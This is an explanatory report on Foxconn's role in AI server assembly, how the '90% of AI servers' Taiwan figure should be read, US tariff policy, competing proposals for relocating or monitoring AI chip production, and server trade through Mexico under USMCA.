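# Foxconn and the concentration of AI hardware production in Taiwan

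## Foxconn's part in building AI servers, and what the Taiwan figures count

Foxconn, formally Hon Hai Precision Industry, is a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, meaning it builds products that other companies design or sell. It became famous for assembling Apple's iPhone and is now also the largest builder of AI servers, the data center computers built around AI chips. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026) describes Foxconn as the biggest server maker for Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips. Another Taiwanese company, TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), makes those chips, mostly in Taiwan.

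China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war or blockade could keep chips and servers from leaving the island, and the world would lose much of its supply of new compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan produces 90% of the world's AI servers* linked this risk to the 90% figure, which has circulated since 2024. The figure is a poor measure of the risk because it appears to include servers that Taiwanese companies build outside Taiwan.

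### From wafer to rack

An AI server starts as a chip design, usually an American one. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom as the main designers.

TSMC then prints the design onto silicon wafers. Taiwan produces 92% of the most advanced logic chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain. That figure comes from a 2021 survey, and some American plants have started production since. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300X, according to the Taipei Times' summary of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. The company also continues to expand in Taiwan, where it was building 13 of its 25 new chip and packaging plants in 2026, an executive said at an industry event (Taipei Times, 2026).

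An AI processor needs stacks of very fast memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply. The memory has to sit so close to the processor that an ordinary circuit board cannot carry all the connections between them. Advanced packaging instead mounts the processor and memory on a shared base, so that they work as one chip. TSMC does roughly 90% of this packaging, according to the market estimate that Akimitsu uses. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States do some of the remaining packaging and testing.

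After packaging, contract manufacturers mount the chips on circuit boards, fit the boards into servers, and fit the servers into racks. The industry numbers these stages, though usage varies a little between companies. At level 6, a server has its case, main board and power supply but lacks its full set of processors, memory and storage. At level 10, it is complete and tested. At level 11, servers are wired together in a rack, and at level 12, the rack also has its software and has passed its tests as a system.

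Foxconn works across all these stages, as do its rivals to varying degrees. *Global server supply chain status and analysis, 2023-2025* (2025), by the Taiwanese research and news firm DIGITIMES, covers seven main manufacturers at level 6 and levels 10 to 12: Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn (a Wistron spinoff that concentrates on cloud data centers), Inventec, Mitac and the Chinese company LCFC. They make parts of the same server in several countries, and many of the servers sent to the United States are finally assembled in Mexico. Carpinelli and colleagues find server assembly much harder to trace than the rest of the chain because it involves so many components.

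Some of these machines are sold under an American brand such as Dell or HPE. Others go straight to a cloud company, increasingly as AI racks, which are cabinets of servers that the manufacturer has wired together, fitted with cooling and tested as one machine.

A rack is harder to get right than the servers inside it. In early 2025 the research firm TrendForce expected Nvidia's GB racks to ship in volume only from the second quarter, partly because suppliers needed time to verify the complicated design, as 劉玟妤 reported for the Taiwanese financial site Anue. Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, points to this sort of difficulty when he objects to the company's image as a simple assembler. He told reporters in October 2026 that its core strengths were processing and vertical integration, meaning that it makes many of the parts as well as the finished product (Tu, 2026, *Foxconn argues it is more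 than a box mover in AI hardware*). Foxconn still depends on others for the AI chips themselves, and it can't complete the racks without packaged chips from TSMC.

### How large Foxconn is

The usual figure for Foxconn's share of the AI server market, 40%, comes from Liu. He gave it in Taipei in April 2025, and AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Leans Into Artificial Intelligence Chips* reports it as a share of "global AI computing". In March 2026 he told a forum in Washington that the company's share of AI servers had passed 40%, Taiwan News reported. Most recently, in a CNBC interview in late October 2026, he again put the share at about 40% and said it could reach 45% in 2027 and 50% within a few years, according to the Chinese news report *富士康董事长刘扬伟：要拿下50%AI服务器市场，产能已被预订一空* (凤凰网, 2026). The 50% aim made English headlines in November, including *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market*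 (Udinmwen, 2026).

The 40% figure comes from Foxconn itself, and none of these reports specifies whether it is a share of revenue or of machines. A full rack costs many times as much as a single server, so a manufacturer that specializes in racks will have a larger share of revenue than of machines. If the 40% is roughly right on any consistent measure, Foxconn's share was roughly flat for eighteen months, and its AI business grew in that time because the market did.

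Foxconn's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was NT$3.016 trillion (about US$92 billion), up 46% from a year earlier. Cloud and networking products brought in 54% of it and consumer electronics, including phones, 29%, according to Morningstar's *Foxconn Maintains Strong Earnings Growth on Resilient AI, Tech Hardware Demand* (2026). The cloud and networking share had been 51% one quarter earlier, and Liu expects it to pass 60% within three to five years, as EconoTimes' *Foxconn Sees Cloud and Networking Exceeding 60% of Sales* (2026) reported. Because this category also includes networking gear, AI servers could have supplied at most about US$50 billion of Foxconn's revenue that quarter.

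Little of this money stays with Foxconn. Its operating margin for the quarter was 3.83%, by the figures in EconoTimes' *Hon Hai Posts Record Quarterly Profit as Cloud and Networking Lead Sales* (2026), and its net profit of NT$77.5 billion was the highest in its history. TSMC earned nearly five times as much, NT$374.7 billion, in the last quarter of 2024, though its revenue for that whole year was smaller than Foxconn's for this one quarter. Part of the gap arises because the price of an AI server includes the chips, its most expensive parts, and most of that money goes to other companies. But thin margins are also to be expected when customers can take their next order to Quanta or Wistron, a choice TSMC's customers don't have to a comparable degree.

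Rivals still might not be able to replace Foxconn quickly. Liu says customers have booked all of the company's capacity for at least the next year and a half, and with servers this scarce, other manufacturers are unlikely to have many idle production lines.

### Where the 90% comes from

Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs gave the 90% figure at a briefing with about twenty industry leaders in early 2024, but reports word it differently. Chuang and Ke's *Taiwan delivers over 90% of global AI server shipments, says MOEA* attributes the shipments to "Taiwanese manufacturers". Tom's Hardware, working from a DIGITIMES report of the same event, wrote that Taiwan "makes" 83% of the world's servers and 90% of its AI servers. Liu was the most explicit, crediting the 90% to Taiwanese contract manufacturers in April 2025.

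One of these claims is about the nationality of the companies and the other is about the location of the factories, and a conflict in the Taiwan Strait would affect the two very differently. A definition from the ministry would settle which one it meant. Without one, the other numbers from the briefing are a good clue. The ministry also credited Taiwanese manufacturers with 78% of the world's laptops. Taiwanese companies do build most laptops, but they moved most of that production to mainland China years ago, so the 78% makes sense only if it counts laptops by the nationality of the manufacturer. The server figures are presumably counted the same way. DIGITIMES's own estimate, that Taiwanese companies account for 80% of shipments of all kinds of servers, is close to the ministry's 83% and is plainly about companies.

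The ministry's production statistics, which cover only factories inside Taiwan, also suggest that the 90% share is not based on where servers are made. Taiwan News reported that those factories made servers worth NT$426.7 billion (US$13.2 billion) from January to July 2024, a pace that would have produced about US$23 billion for the year. TrendForce valued all AI servers sold worldwide in 2024 at about US$205 billion, so a 90% share by location would have required about US$185 billion of production in Taiwan. Even if output had doubled for the last five months, the year's total would have been only about US$32 billion, including ordinary servers.

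This check is crude because the ministry and TrendForce may value a server differently, particularly when the customer supplies the chips and the factory records only its own work. In that case, Taiwan's real share was higher than the roughly 11% calculated here, but the two valuations would have to differ enormously for it to reach 90%.

Server production on this scale is new to Taiwan. Until 2017, the island made only a little over NT$10 billion worth of servers a year, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs (經濟部) bulletin *受惠人工智慧應用需求持續強勁，伺服器產值將續創佳績* (2025). The ministry attributes the growth since then to the trade dispute between the United States and China, government efforts to bring Taiwanese manufacturers home, and, later, demand for AI. In the first nine months of 2024, 79% of Taiwan's server exports went to the United States, up from 8% in 2017.

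Taiwan's share of AI server assembly, counted by factory location, has probably risen since 2024. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in September 2025 that Taiwan's AI server exports had doubled, according to Chuang's *Taiwan semiconductor industry holds home advantage, says economics minister*. TrendForce had expected the world market to grow by about 45% that year. If both figures are right, production was growing faster in Taiwan than elsewhere.

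Even the trade press confuses the two meanings. The DIGITIMES headline *Taiwan's 90% AI server market share at risk as manufacturers expand globally* makes sense only if the 90% is a share by location, because the share held by Taiwanese companies doesn't change when one of them opens a plant in Texas.

### Concentration by firm and by location

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. With each share *s* written as a percentage:

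HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. American competition authorities treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture.

Akimitsu applies the index to each layer of the AI supply chain. Cloud computing scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, and advanced packaging 8,100, which is the square of TSMC's 90% share. Akimitsu doesn't score server assembly, but the shares above are enough to estimate a score and to see how much it depends on what is counted.

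| What is counted | Share | Points it adds to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging, by firm | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
| AI server assembly, by firm | Foxconn, about 40% | 1,600 |
| AI server assembly, by nationality of the firm | Taiwan, about 90% | 8,100 |
| Server output by factory location, against the world AI server market (2024, rough) | Taiwan, about 11% | about 120 |

Foxconn's 1,600 points are only part of the total for assembly by firm, since its rivals add their own. If six rivals split the other 60% equally, the index would be 2,200, the equivalent of four or five equal firms. The total would fall below 1,800 only if more than eighteen equal rivals shared that 60%, far more than the industry has. So assembly is probably a highly concentrated market by the American standard, though not by a wide margin. At the 45% share that Liu hopes for in 2027, Foxconn alone would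 contribute 2,025 points. Packaging is far more concentrated, with a score equivalent to 1.2 firms.

Akimitsu finds a similar gap for developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones. The index by firm is only about 490 for 2025, but the index by country had reached roughly 5,500 by 2026 because nearly all of the developers are American or Chinese. Both figures are correct, but the first is relevant to competition between companies and the second to rivalry between states.

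A count by nationality can mislead badly, though, about the supply of AI hardware in a war. It gives Taiwanese server assembly the same 8,100 points as TSMC's packaging. But the packaging score describes a single company with most of its lines in Taiwan, while the assembly score covers half a dozen companies that compete for the same orders and run factories in many countries. Foxconn alone has 233 manufacturing sites in 24 countries, according to Liu. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off the factories on the island, whoever owns them, but a Taiwanese-owned plant in Mexico could keep running as long as it had chips to install.

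## Four positions on Taiwan's place in AI hardware

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that AI servers need chips from Taiwan, wherever companies assemble the servers. They disagree about whether production should move, where it should go, and whether the United States should use tariffs to move it. The American government wants factories in the United States. Several Washington think tanks would rather spread them among friendly countries, and Taiwan's leaders want the most advanced work to stay on the island. Some AI safety researchers value the concentration because they think a treaty limiting AI would be easier to enforce if only a few factories made the chips.

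### Bring production to the United States

In *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, the Coalition for Prosperous America, a lobby group for domestic producers, argues for production in American factories. It credits tariffs and export controls with pushing server production out of China, whose share of American imports of computers and servers fell from 51% in 2020 to 4% in 2025. But production moved to Taiwan, Mexico and Southeast Asia, and the United States still imports more than 95% of its servers. The coalition calls this production "rerouted" and wants it "reshored". It warns that one disruption in the Taiwan Strait would expose how little the moves have reduced American dependence on imports.

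The US government reasons in much the same way. According to the White House's January 14, 2026 proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. On this view, depending on even a friendly foreign supplier is a weakness, because a war or blockade could cut off the supply.

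In practice the administration has taxed AI servers very little. When President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most trading partners in April 2025, he exempted computers, servers and chips within days. The same month, the Commerce Department began investigating chip imports under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds.

The January 2026 proclamation came out of that investigation. It put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips and some products containing them, but exempted nearly every American use: data centers, research, startups, repairs, public agencies, and consumer and industrial products. Importers can't reclaim the duty if they re-export the chips, so the tariff seems to fall mainly on chips that pass through the United States to buyers abroad. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*,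 reports that US$143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. The proclamation also described a possible second phase, with broader and higher tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American chip production.

A day later, Washington and Taipei signed a memorandum on trade and investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* lists two Taiwanese commitments of at least $250 billion each. Taiwanese companies are to invest the first sum directly in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan is to provide the second in credit guarantees, which are promises to cover loans for further investment if borrowers default. In return, the United States capped its reciprocal tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%.

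The memorandum also rewards chipmakers for building in America. While a Taiwanese company is building a US chip plant, it may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened a 100% tariff on chip companies that don't build in America.

A fuller trade agreement followed the January memorandum in February 2026, subject to review by Taiwan's legislature. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* says the memorandum also anticipates more Taiwanese investment in electronics manufacturing services such as Foxconn's, including for AI.

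The best-known number attached to the deal, 40%, comes from Lutnick and appears in neither fact sheet. He told CNBC in January that the objective was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States (Kapoor, *US, Taiwan reach trade deal with lower tariffs*, 2026). Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who led its negotiators, said in February that she had told the Americans this was "impossible" (Cyprus Mail, *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent*, 2026). But Lutnick said again in a September interview that Taiwan would bring 40% of its chip production to America (TaiwanPlus, *Lutnick*).

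Part of this dispute may be about what the 40% is a share of. If Taiwanese companies moved 40% of their present capacity in Taiwan to the United States, the island would lose that much. If they kept all of it and built new American plants until those made 40% of the combined total, the new plants would need two-thirds of Taiwan's present capacity, and more if Taiwan kept growing. Taiwan's capacity is growing, and TSMC is still building plants there. The company has also raised its American commitment by $100 billion to $265 billion, for 12 chip and packaging plants, and the U.S. Department of Commerce credits the January deal for the increase.

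The reciprocal tariffs later lost their legal basis. In July 2026 the United States instead used Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, to set a 10% duty for Taiwan, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026).

The data center exemption matters more for servers, and its future is unclear. The proclamation required Lutnick to submit a report on the market for data center chips by July 1, but none had appeared by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). Around the same time, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the government might put tariffs on servers and drop the exemption (*Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*). In early September, Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy that would spare companies producing in the United States, according to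 The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The exemption was still under review on October 23, when the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, published *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026).

Opponents of a server tariff argue that it would mostly make compute more expensive for several years, because chip plants take so long to start producing. An American plant needs more than three years on average to get from permitting to first production, according to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*. Supporters can reply that the government has exempted servers almost continuously, so the failure to bring production home doesn't show that a tariff wouldn't work. They can add that the tariffs on China did move factories.

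That reply is fair for assembly but weaker for chips. Even for assembly, the Chinese precedent is imperfect, because companies leaving China could go to Mexico or Vietnam, where labor is cheap. A tariff on servers from every country would push them toward the United States, one of the most expensive places to build.

### Spread production among allies and leave the buildout untaxed

CCIA paid for the tariff brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CCIA's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which would bear much of the cost of a server tariff. The brief wrongly dates the chip proclamation to January 2025, before the investigation behind it began that April.

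CSIS expects the United States to spend $2.7 trillion on data centers by 2030, about 54% of it on chips. It considers four ways of taxing the chips, at rates of up to 100%.

| What the United States would tax | CSIS's estimate |
|---|---|
| All imported chips and goods containing them | At 100%, adds $1.44 trillion (53%) to the cost |
| Goods containing chips, but not chips imported on their own | About 20% less burden than taxing both |
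| Imports from everywhere except Taiwan | At 100%, adds $379 billion |
| Any of these, sparing companies that build in the United States | Minimal added cost |

Some of these numbers look too high. CSIS says 60% of data center chips would face the broadest tariff, but the $1.44 trillion figure is roughly the value of all the chips. Doubling the price of 60% of them would add about $860 billion. With Taiwan exempt, CSIS applies the tariff to 15.8% of a $1.2 trillion chip bill, which comes to about $190 billion, half the published figure.

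At a more realistic rate of 25%, the broadest tariff would have a corrected cost of around $215 billion, or 8% of the buildout. CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would raise construction costs by 15.6%. Its figure may be higher because customs would tax a server's whole price, not only the chips in it. CCIA says the tariff would put about $900 billion of investment at risk from 2027 to 2031.

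The 20% finding is more useful, and it reflects how chips enter the United States. About 80% of imported chips, by value, arrive inside other goods. Servers accounted for roughly 72% of the value of imports of GPUs, the main type of AI chip, in 2025. Exempting chips but not servers therefore frees only the remaining 20% of chip imports.

That describes current trade, but the tariff would change it. If chips entered free and servers paid 25%, companies would have a strong reason to import the chips separately and assemble the servers in America. The tax would apply to the full price of a server, most of which is chips, and Foxconn's thin margin couldn't absorb it. CSIS agrees that this design would encourage American assembly, after a ramp-up of several years. As assembly moved, the cost of the tariff would shrink. But the chips would still come from Taiwan, so the United States would gain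 server plants without reducing its main dependence.

CSIS proposes a five-year tariff exemption for chips going into American data centers. Tariffs would then phase in as domestic chip production reached set milestones, and companies using the exemption would report each year on where they buy and what they are building. CSIS also wants faster permits, more technician training and joint exemptions with Japan, South Korea, the European Union and Taiwan. This proposal may be closer to the administration's position than it sounds. Lutnick's promise that companies producing in America won't pay tariffs resembles the last row of the table, which CSIS thinks would cost the buildout very little. For the same reason, that promise might put little pressure on large companies that have already promised American factories.

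*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a reason to worry less about tariffs. It models the finances of a 100-megawatt data center over twelve years in ten countries. In the United States, opening a year late costs about $550 million, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion. If buyers absorb 60% of a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, the tariff costs $172 million, less than 2% of the total. This tariff is narrower than the ones CSIS considers, but the result still suggests that slow permits and grid connections do more damage than tariffs.

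Their main proposal is a loose coalition of democracies that would build data centers in many countries and cooperate on the supply chain. Clusters in Canada, northern Europe and Australia would make the network less vulnerable to the loss of any one site. This would spread out data centers more than hardware production, and a new data center in Finland would depend on the same Taiwanese chips as one in Texas.

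*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, focuses more on the factories. It finds that chip production had become the tightest limit on new compute. Customers had booked all the output of TSMC's planned fourth Arizona plant before construction began. The paper warns that governments acting separately will all subsidize the same well-known bottlenecks and neglect less visible inputs. It recommends that Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the AI supply chain with allies, coordinate the investment so that each country builds on its existing strengths and the supply chain has no single point of failure.

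Those two aims conflict. Taiwan's existing strength is making the most advanced chips, so a plan that follows existing strengths would leave the biggest single point of failure in Taiwan. A second source would cost more, and CNAS doesn't say who would pay for it.

The Coalition for a Prosperous America would add that companies have already spread server production among friendly countries, and over the same years Taiwan's server exports to the United States grew tenfold. Advocates of the allied approach can reasonably reply that companies made those moves to avoid tariffs on China, without any joint plan to reduce reliance on Taiwan, and that a tax on allied hardware wouldn't produce a new chip plant any sooner.

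### Keep the core in Taiwan and build regionally

Young Liu, Foxconn's chairman, argues that no country can decouple from Taiwan's suppliers, but he also says supply chains are becoming local. Both claims can be true if assembly moves close to the customer while the chips and many other parts keep coming from Taiwan. Foxconn already has factories in many countries, so it is well placed to profit from that arrangement.

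Taiwan's government takes a similar line on chips. In January 2026 Cheng called the American investments "an extension and expansion of Taiwan's technology industry" and denied that they were a relocation, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Moving 40% of Taiwan chip production to U.S. 'impossible'* (2026) reported that her negotiators also told the United States the most advanced technologies would remain in Taiwan. Her reason is that Taiwan built its chip industry over decades as a whole system of companies. A chip plant in Arizona is only one piece of that system, and its suppliers of chemicals, tools and parts would have to follow.

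Costs partly support her view. CSIS estimates that a plant for older types of logic chip costs 10% more to build in the United States than in Taiwan and 35% more to operate, even after American subsidies. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, has estimated that making a chip in Arizona costs 50% more than in Taiwan. The extra cost may not matter much for AI chips, because Nvidia's customers are short of them at almost any price. That would explain why they are booking Arizona's output years ahead. TSMC's own American plans also suggest that much of the industry can move, given enough time and money.

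Liu and Cheng both have an obvious interest in keeping production in Taiwan. The bigger problem with their argument is that if no country can do without Taiwan's suppliers, a war that stopped them would hurt every country, and Foxconn's regional plants would run out of chips along with everyone else's. The usual Taiwanese reply is the silicon shield, the idea that this shared dependence deters an attack or brings foreign help. Cheaper chips are not evidence that governments would behave this way in a crisis.

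### Keep production concentrated enough to monitor

Supporters of an international limit on AI development care where hardware comes from for a different reason. Rival governments would sign such a treaty only if they could check that the others were obeying it. Advanced chips are physical objects, while software is easy to copy and hide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that governments can track where compute is and who owns it, and that compute depends on a handful of suppliers.

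American policymakers already want to use these features against China. CNAS proposes selling high-bandwidth memory only to approved chip designers, which is practical because so few companies need to buy it. A House committee has unanimously backed a bill requiring exported AI chips to verify their location. A treaty would need similar tools, but China would have to take part.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, published a draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train any AI model. Inspectors would enforce the cap by tracking AI chips through production, including server assembly, and into data centers. Any cluster more powerful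 than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would have to be in a declared facility. One of Nvidia's Blackwell racks holds 72 chips, each faster than an H100, so a single missing rack would be a serious violation.

New assembly plants would make the inspectors' job harder, but probably not impossible while chip production stays concentrated. Inspectors could count chips as they leave packaging, most of which TSMC does, and then require every assembly plant to account for the chips it received. If a server factory diverted chips, the totals would not match. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare a plant's uranium with its records.

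The counts would never match perfectly, because some chips fail and factories scrap them. If ten million chips a year went through assembly and inspectors couldn't account for 0.1% of them, that would be 10,000 chips, enough for more than 130 racks. Inspectors would know from the count that chips were missing but not which plant had lost them, and the search would take longer with a hundred plants in many countries than with ten in one country. So assembly does matter to the treaty, mostly because chips can disappear there after inspectors have counted them.

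Uncounted chip plants would be a worse problem, since nobody would know how many chips to look for. Secret or uninspected production in China might create this problem, but a dozen more TSMC plants in Arizona wouldn't, because inspectors could visit them and check the company's records. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's AI chip output in 2025 at only 1% to 4% of America's, but the Chinese government is spending heavily to raise it.

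The governance argument therefore favors having few chipmakers and few chip plants, but it doesn't require them to be in Taiwan. The same number of plants in Arizona or Japan would be just as easy to inspect and much less exposed to a blockade. That partly answers the objection that, with production so concentrated, one war could disrupt the world's supply of compute, though any small group of factories is more fragile than a large one.

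Chips already in use are harder to deal with. Companies have installed millions that no treaty inspector has counted, and they add more every year. Better training methods also let developers do more with the same hardware. The draft agreement concedes that such advances could weaken it and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

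## Whether server plants in Mexico and the United States reduce dependence on Taiwan

Foxconn and its rivals now assemble a large share of America's AI servers in Mexico, and they are adding plants in Texas. This has done little to reduce dependence on Taiwan, because the most valuable parts of each server still come from there, often already assembled. The new plants give customers a backup for the last stages of production, but they can only operate as long as chips keep arriving.

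### Foxconn's plants outside Taiwan

Foxconn has the largest Mexican operations of any Taiwanese contract manufacturer, according to *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*, an article by Kelly for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. It already had factories in Chihuahua, on the Texas border, and in 2024 it disclosed a $241 million expansion there to make AI servers. That October it also announced a plant in Guadalajara that would be the world's largest site for assembling Nvidia's GB200, a module that combines two AI chips with a general-purpose processor.

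The Guadalajara plant was due to open in early 2026. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reported that in April Foxconn still described a plant near the city as under construction, so at least part of the project was probably late. Other factories in Jalisco were already busy. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico’s soaring tech exports have taken the lead over the automotive sector* reported that the state supplied 23% of Mexico's computer exports in 2025, though that share covers every manufacturer there.

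Official investment figures show little of this. *Taiwán gana terreno en la industria de IA en México* (Tapia, 2026) reports that Mexico recorded only $40 million of direct investment from Taiwan in 2025. Taiwanese companies send much of their foreign investment through holding companies in third countries, as Kelly points out, so Mexico may be recording some of the money under those countries.

Foxconn's main AI server site in the United States is in Houston, where it bought 35 hectares and a large building for $142 million in 2025. The Taipei Times reported that the site would at first serve customers other than Apple. That plan evidently changed, because by July 2026 Foxconn was spending another $71.9 million on the property to expand production of Apple's servers, with construction due to finish in early 2027, according to The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing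 facility in Houston* (2026).

Foxconn put a further US$295 million into its Houston subsidiary in March 2026. Chung and Huang (2026) reported in *Foxconn injects new funds into U.S. unit, said to be AI-server related* that the company gave no purpose, but an industry source said the money was for AI servers. On December 1, Nvidia announced that Foxconn would assemble and test modular data center units in Houston before shipping them. Deliveries should begin in early 2027, according to 财联社's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元 预计2027年初交付* (2026).

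Foxconn's current output of Nvidia hardware in Houston is less clear. *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant* (Lee, 2026) describes the plant Wistron opened in Dallas on July 21, 2026, as the first American mass-production plant among Nvidia's manufacturing partners. If that is right, Foxconn wasn't yet mass-producing Nvidia hardware in Houston.

Foxconn's other American projects were mostly plans when it announced them. In November 2025, Wisconsin's economic development agency said Foxconn would invest another $569 million in the state, where it already made data center hardware, and add nearly 1,400 jobs. In Ohio, Foxconn sold its former electric vehicle plant at Lordstown to SoftBank for $375 million in August 2025, and the two companies planned to make equipment there for Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. OpenAI also agreed in November 2025 to design AI racks with Foxconn,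 which would make parts for them in the United States, but OpenAI didn't commit to buying any.

Foxconn has also been expanding AI server production in Vietnam, according to the Taipei Times. Vietnam was the third-largest source of American computer imports in 2025, at $34.4 billion according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, but that total includes laptops and other companies' products.

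Young Liu said in March 2026 that Foxconn would grow from about 8,000 American employees to more than 10,000 by the end of the year. He also expected about $100 billion of revenue in the United States in 2026, which would be $10 million for each of 10,000 employees. Assembly work alone could not be worth that much, so most of the revenue must come from the chips and other parts inside the machines, or from machines that Foxconn built elsewhere and sold in America. Automation explains some of the high revenue per employee. Liu said production lines that once needed 30 to 40 workers now need five, Taiwan News reported.

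Server plants are also cheap compared with chip plants. Eight Taiwanese electronics manufacturers have disclosed about $2.9 billion of factory purchases and plans in Texas since January 2024, nearly half of their American total (Wang, 2026, *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion*). TSMC alone has promised $265 billion. The lower cost of server plants is partly why assembly has moved first. Foxconn still aims to raise its worldwide capital spending by more than 30% in 2026 (Tu, 2026, *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico*).

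### How a Taiwanese server becomes North American

The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, makes it easy to send servers through Mexico. Under its general rules, a product built from foreign parts counts as North American only if work done in the region changes it enough, which often means moving it into a different customs category. Computers are exempt from that test. A provision called General Note 11(p) treats computers, processing units, storage and many computer parts as North American when they enter the United States from Mexico or Canada.

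American customs officials apply the provision literally. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *USMCA Eligibility of Chinese Components; General Note 11(p)* (2020) accepted Chinese computer equipment that workers in Mexico would only sort, pack and ship. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States*, an essay on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, notes that manufacturers have less reason to look for Mexican suppliers when no share of regional content is required.

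In a later case, Pegatron, another Taiwanese manufacturer, asked how customs would treat an AI rack with Nvidia's GB300 chips that it assembles in Mexico. Workers fit 18 servers from Taiwan, called compute trays, into the rack, add cooling, power and networking, run the cables, and test the result. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) found that the trays and the finished rack belong to the same customs category, so the rack appears to fail the general test, but it qualifies because processing units are on the special list.

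The same rack can count as North American under the trade agreement, but customs ruled that it comes from Taiwan for tariffs aimed at particular countries. The trays do the computing, and the work in Mexico doesn't turn them into a new product.

The ordinary American duty on these racks is zero, so USMCA status helps only when an extra tariff exempts goods that have it. The tariffs of April 2025 exempted such goods from Mexico, which made importing from there attractive. But within days the United States also exempted servers from nearly everywhere, so companies no longer needed to import them from Mexico to avoid the tariff. For a rack like Pegatron's, the server exemption may have been the more useful protection from the start, because a tariff on Taiwanese goods could otherwise have applied to it.

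Tariff exemptions have continued to cover much of the trade. About 69% of AI-related imports were on at least one exemption list, according to a Minneapolis Fed study summarized in *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market* (Bove, 2026). The average tariff on those products was 4.5% at the end of 2025, compared with 12.1% on other goods.

If the server exemption ended, the origin rules would matter again, and they may not stay this loose. In September 2026, the United States was reportedly pressing Mexico to tighten the rules for AI hardware and limit parts from outside North America, particularly China (Lee, 2026, *US-Mexico trade talks put AI servers in focus*). HR Ratings' *Comercio exterior al primer semestre 2026* notes that the three countries have also failed to extend the agreement for another 16 years and will review it annually instead.

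A strict content rule would be very hard for servers to meet. UBS estimates that more than 95% of the inputs for computers and other electronics made in Mexico are imported, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers*. An official in Chihuahua said that 3% to 7% Mexican content was a realistic goal for servers, compared with 39% for cars. In one passage, *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States* treats that goal as the current share.

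### What the trade figures count

Mexico passed Taiwan as a source of American server imports in the second quarter of 2026, with a share of nearly 40%, according to the Mexican bank Banamex. Taiwan was still slightly ahead for the first half of the year. Mexico had also led earlier, with roughly 70% of server exports to the United States between 2019 and 2022, according to CSIS. Taiwan's share then grew, so the United States came to rely more on servers shipped directly from Taiwan even while Foxconn and others were expanding in Mexico.

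The published totals differ widely. S&P Global's *Picture This* (2026), which covers Mexico's exports to every country, gives the largest figure for the first half of 2026.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Mexico | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Server exports to the United States | 2025 | $80 billion | $86 billion |
| Coalition for a Prosperous America | US imports of all computers | 2025 | $89.9 billion | $86.4 billion |
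| Kelly | Mexico's exports of all computers | 2025 | Over $85 billion | Not given |
| S&P Global | Mexico's server exports to all countries | First half of 2026 | $82.9 billion | Not given |
| Banamex, in Mexico News Daily | Server exports to the United States | First half of 2026 | $60.4 billion | $72.2 billion |
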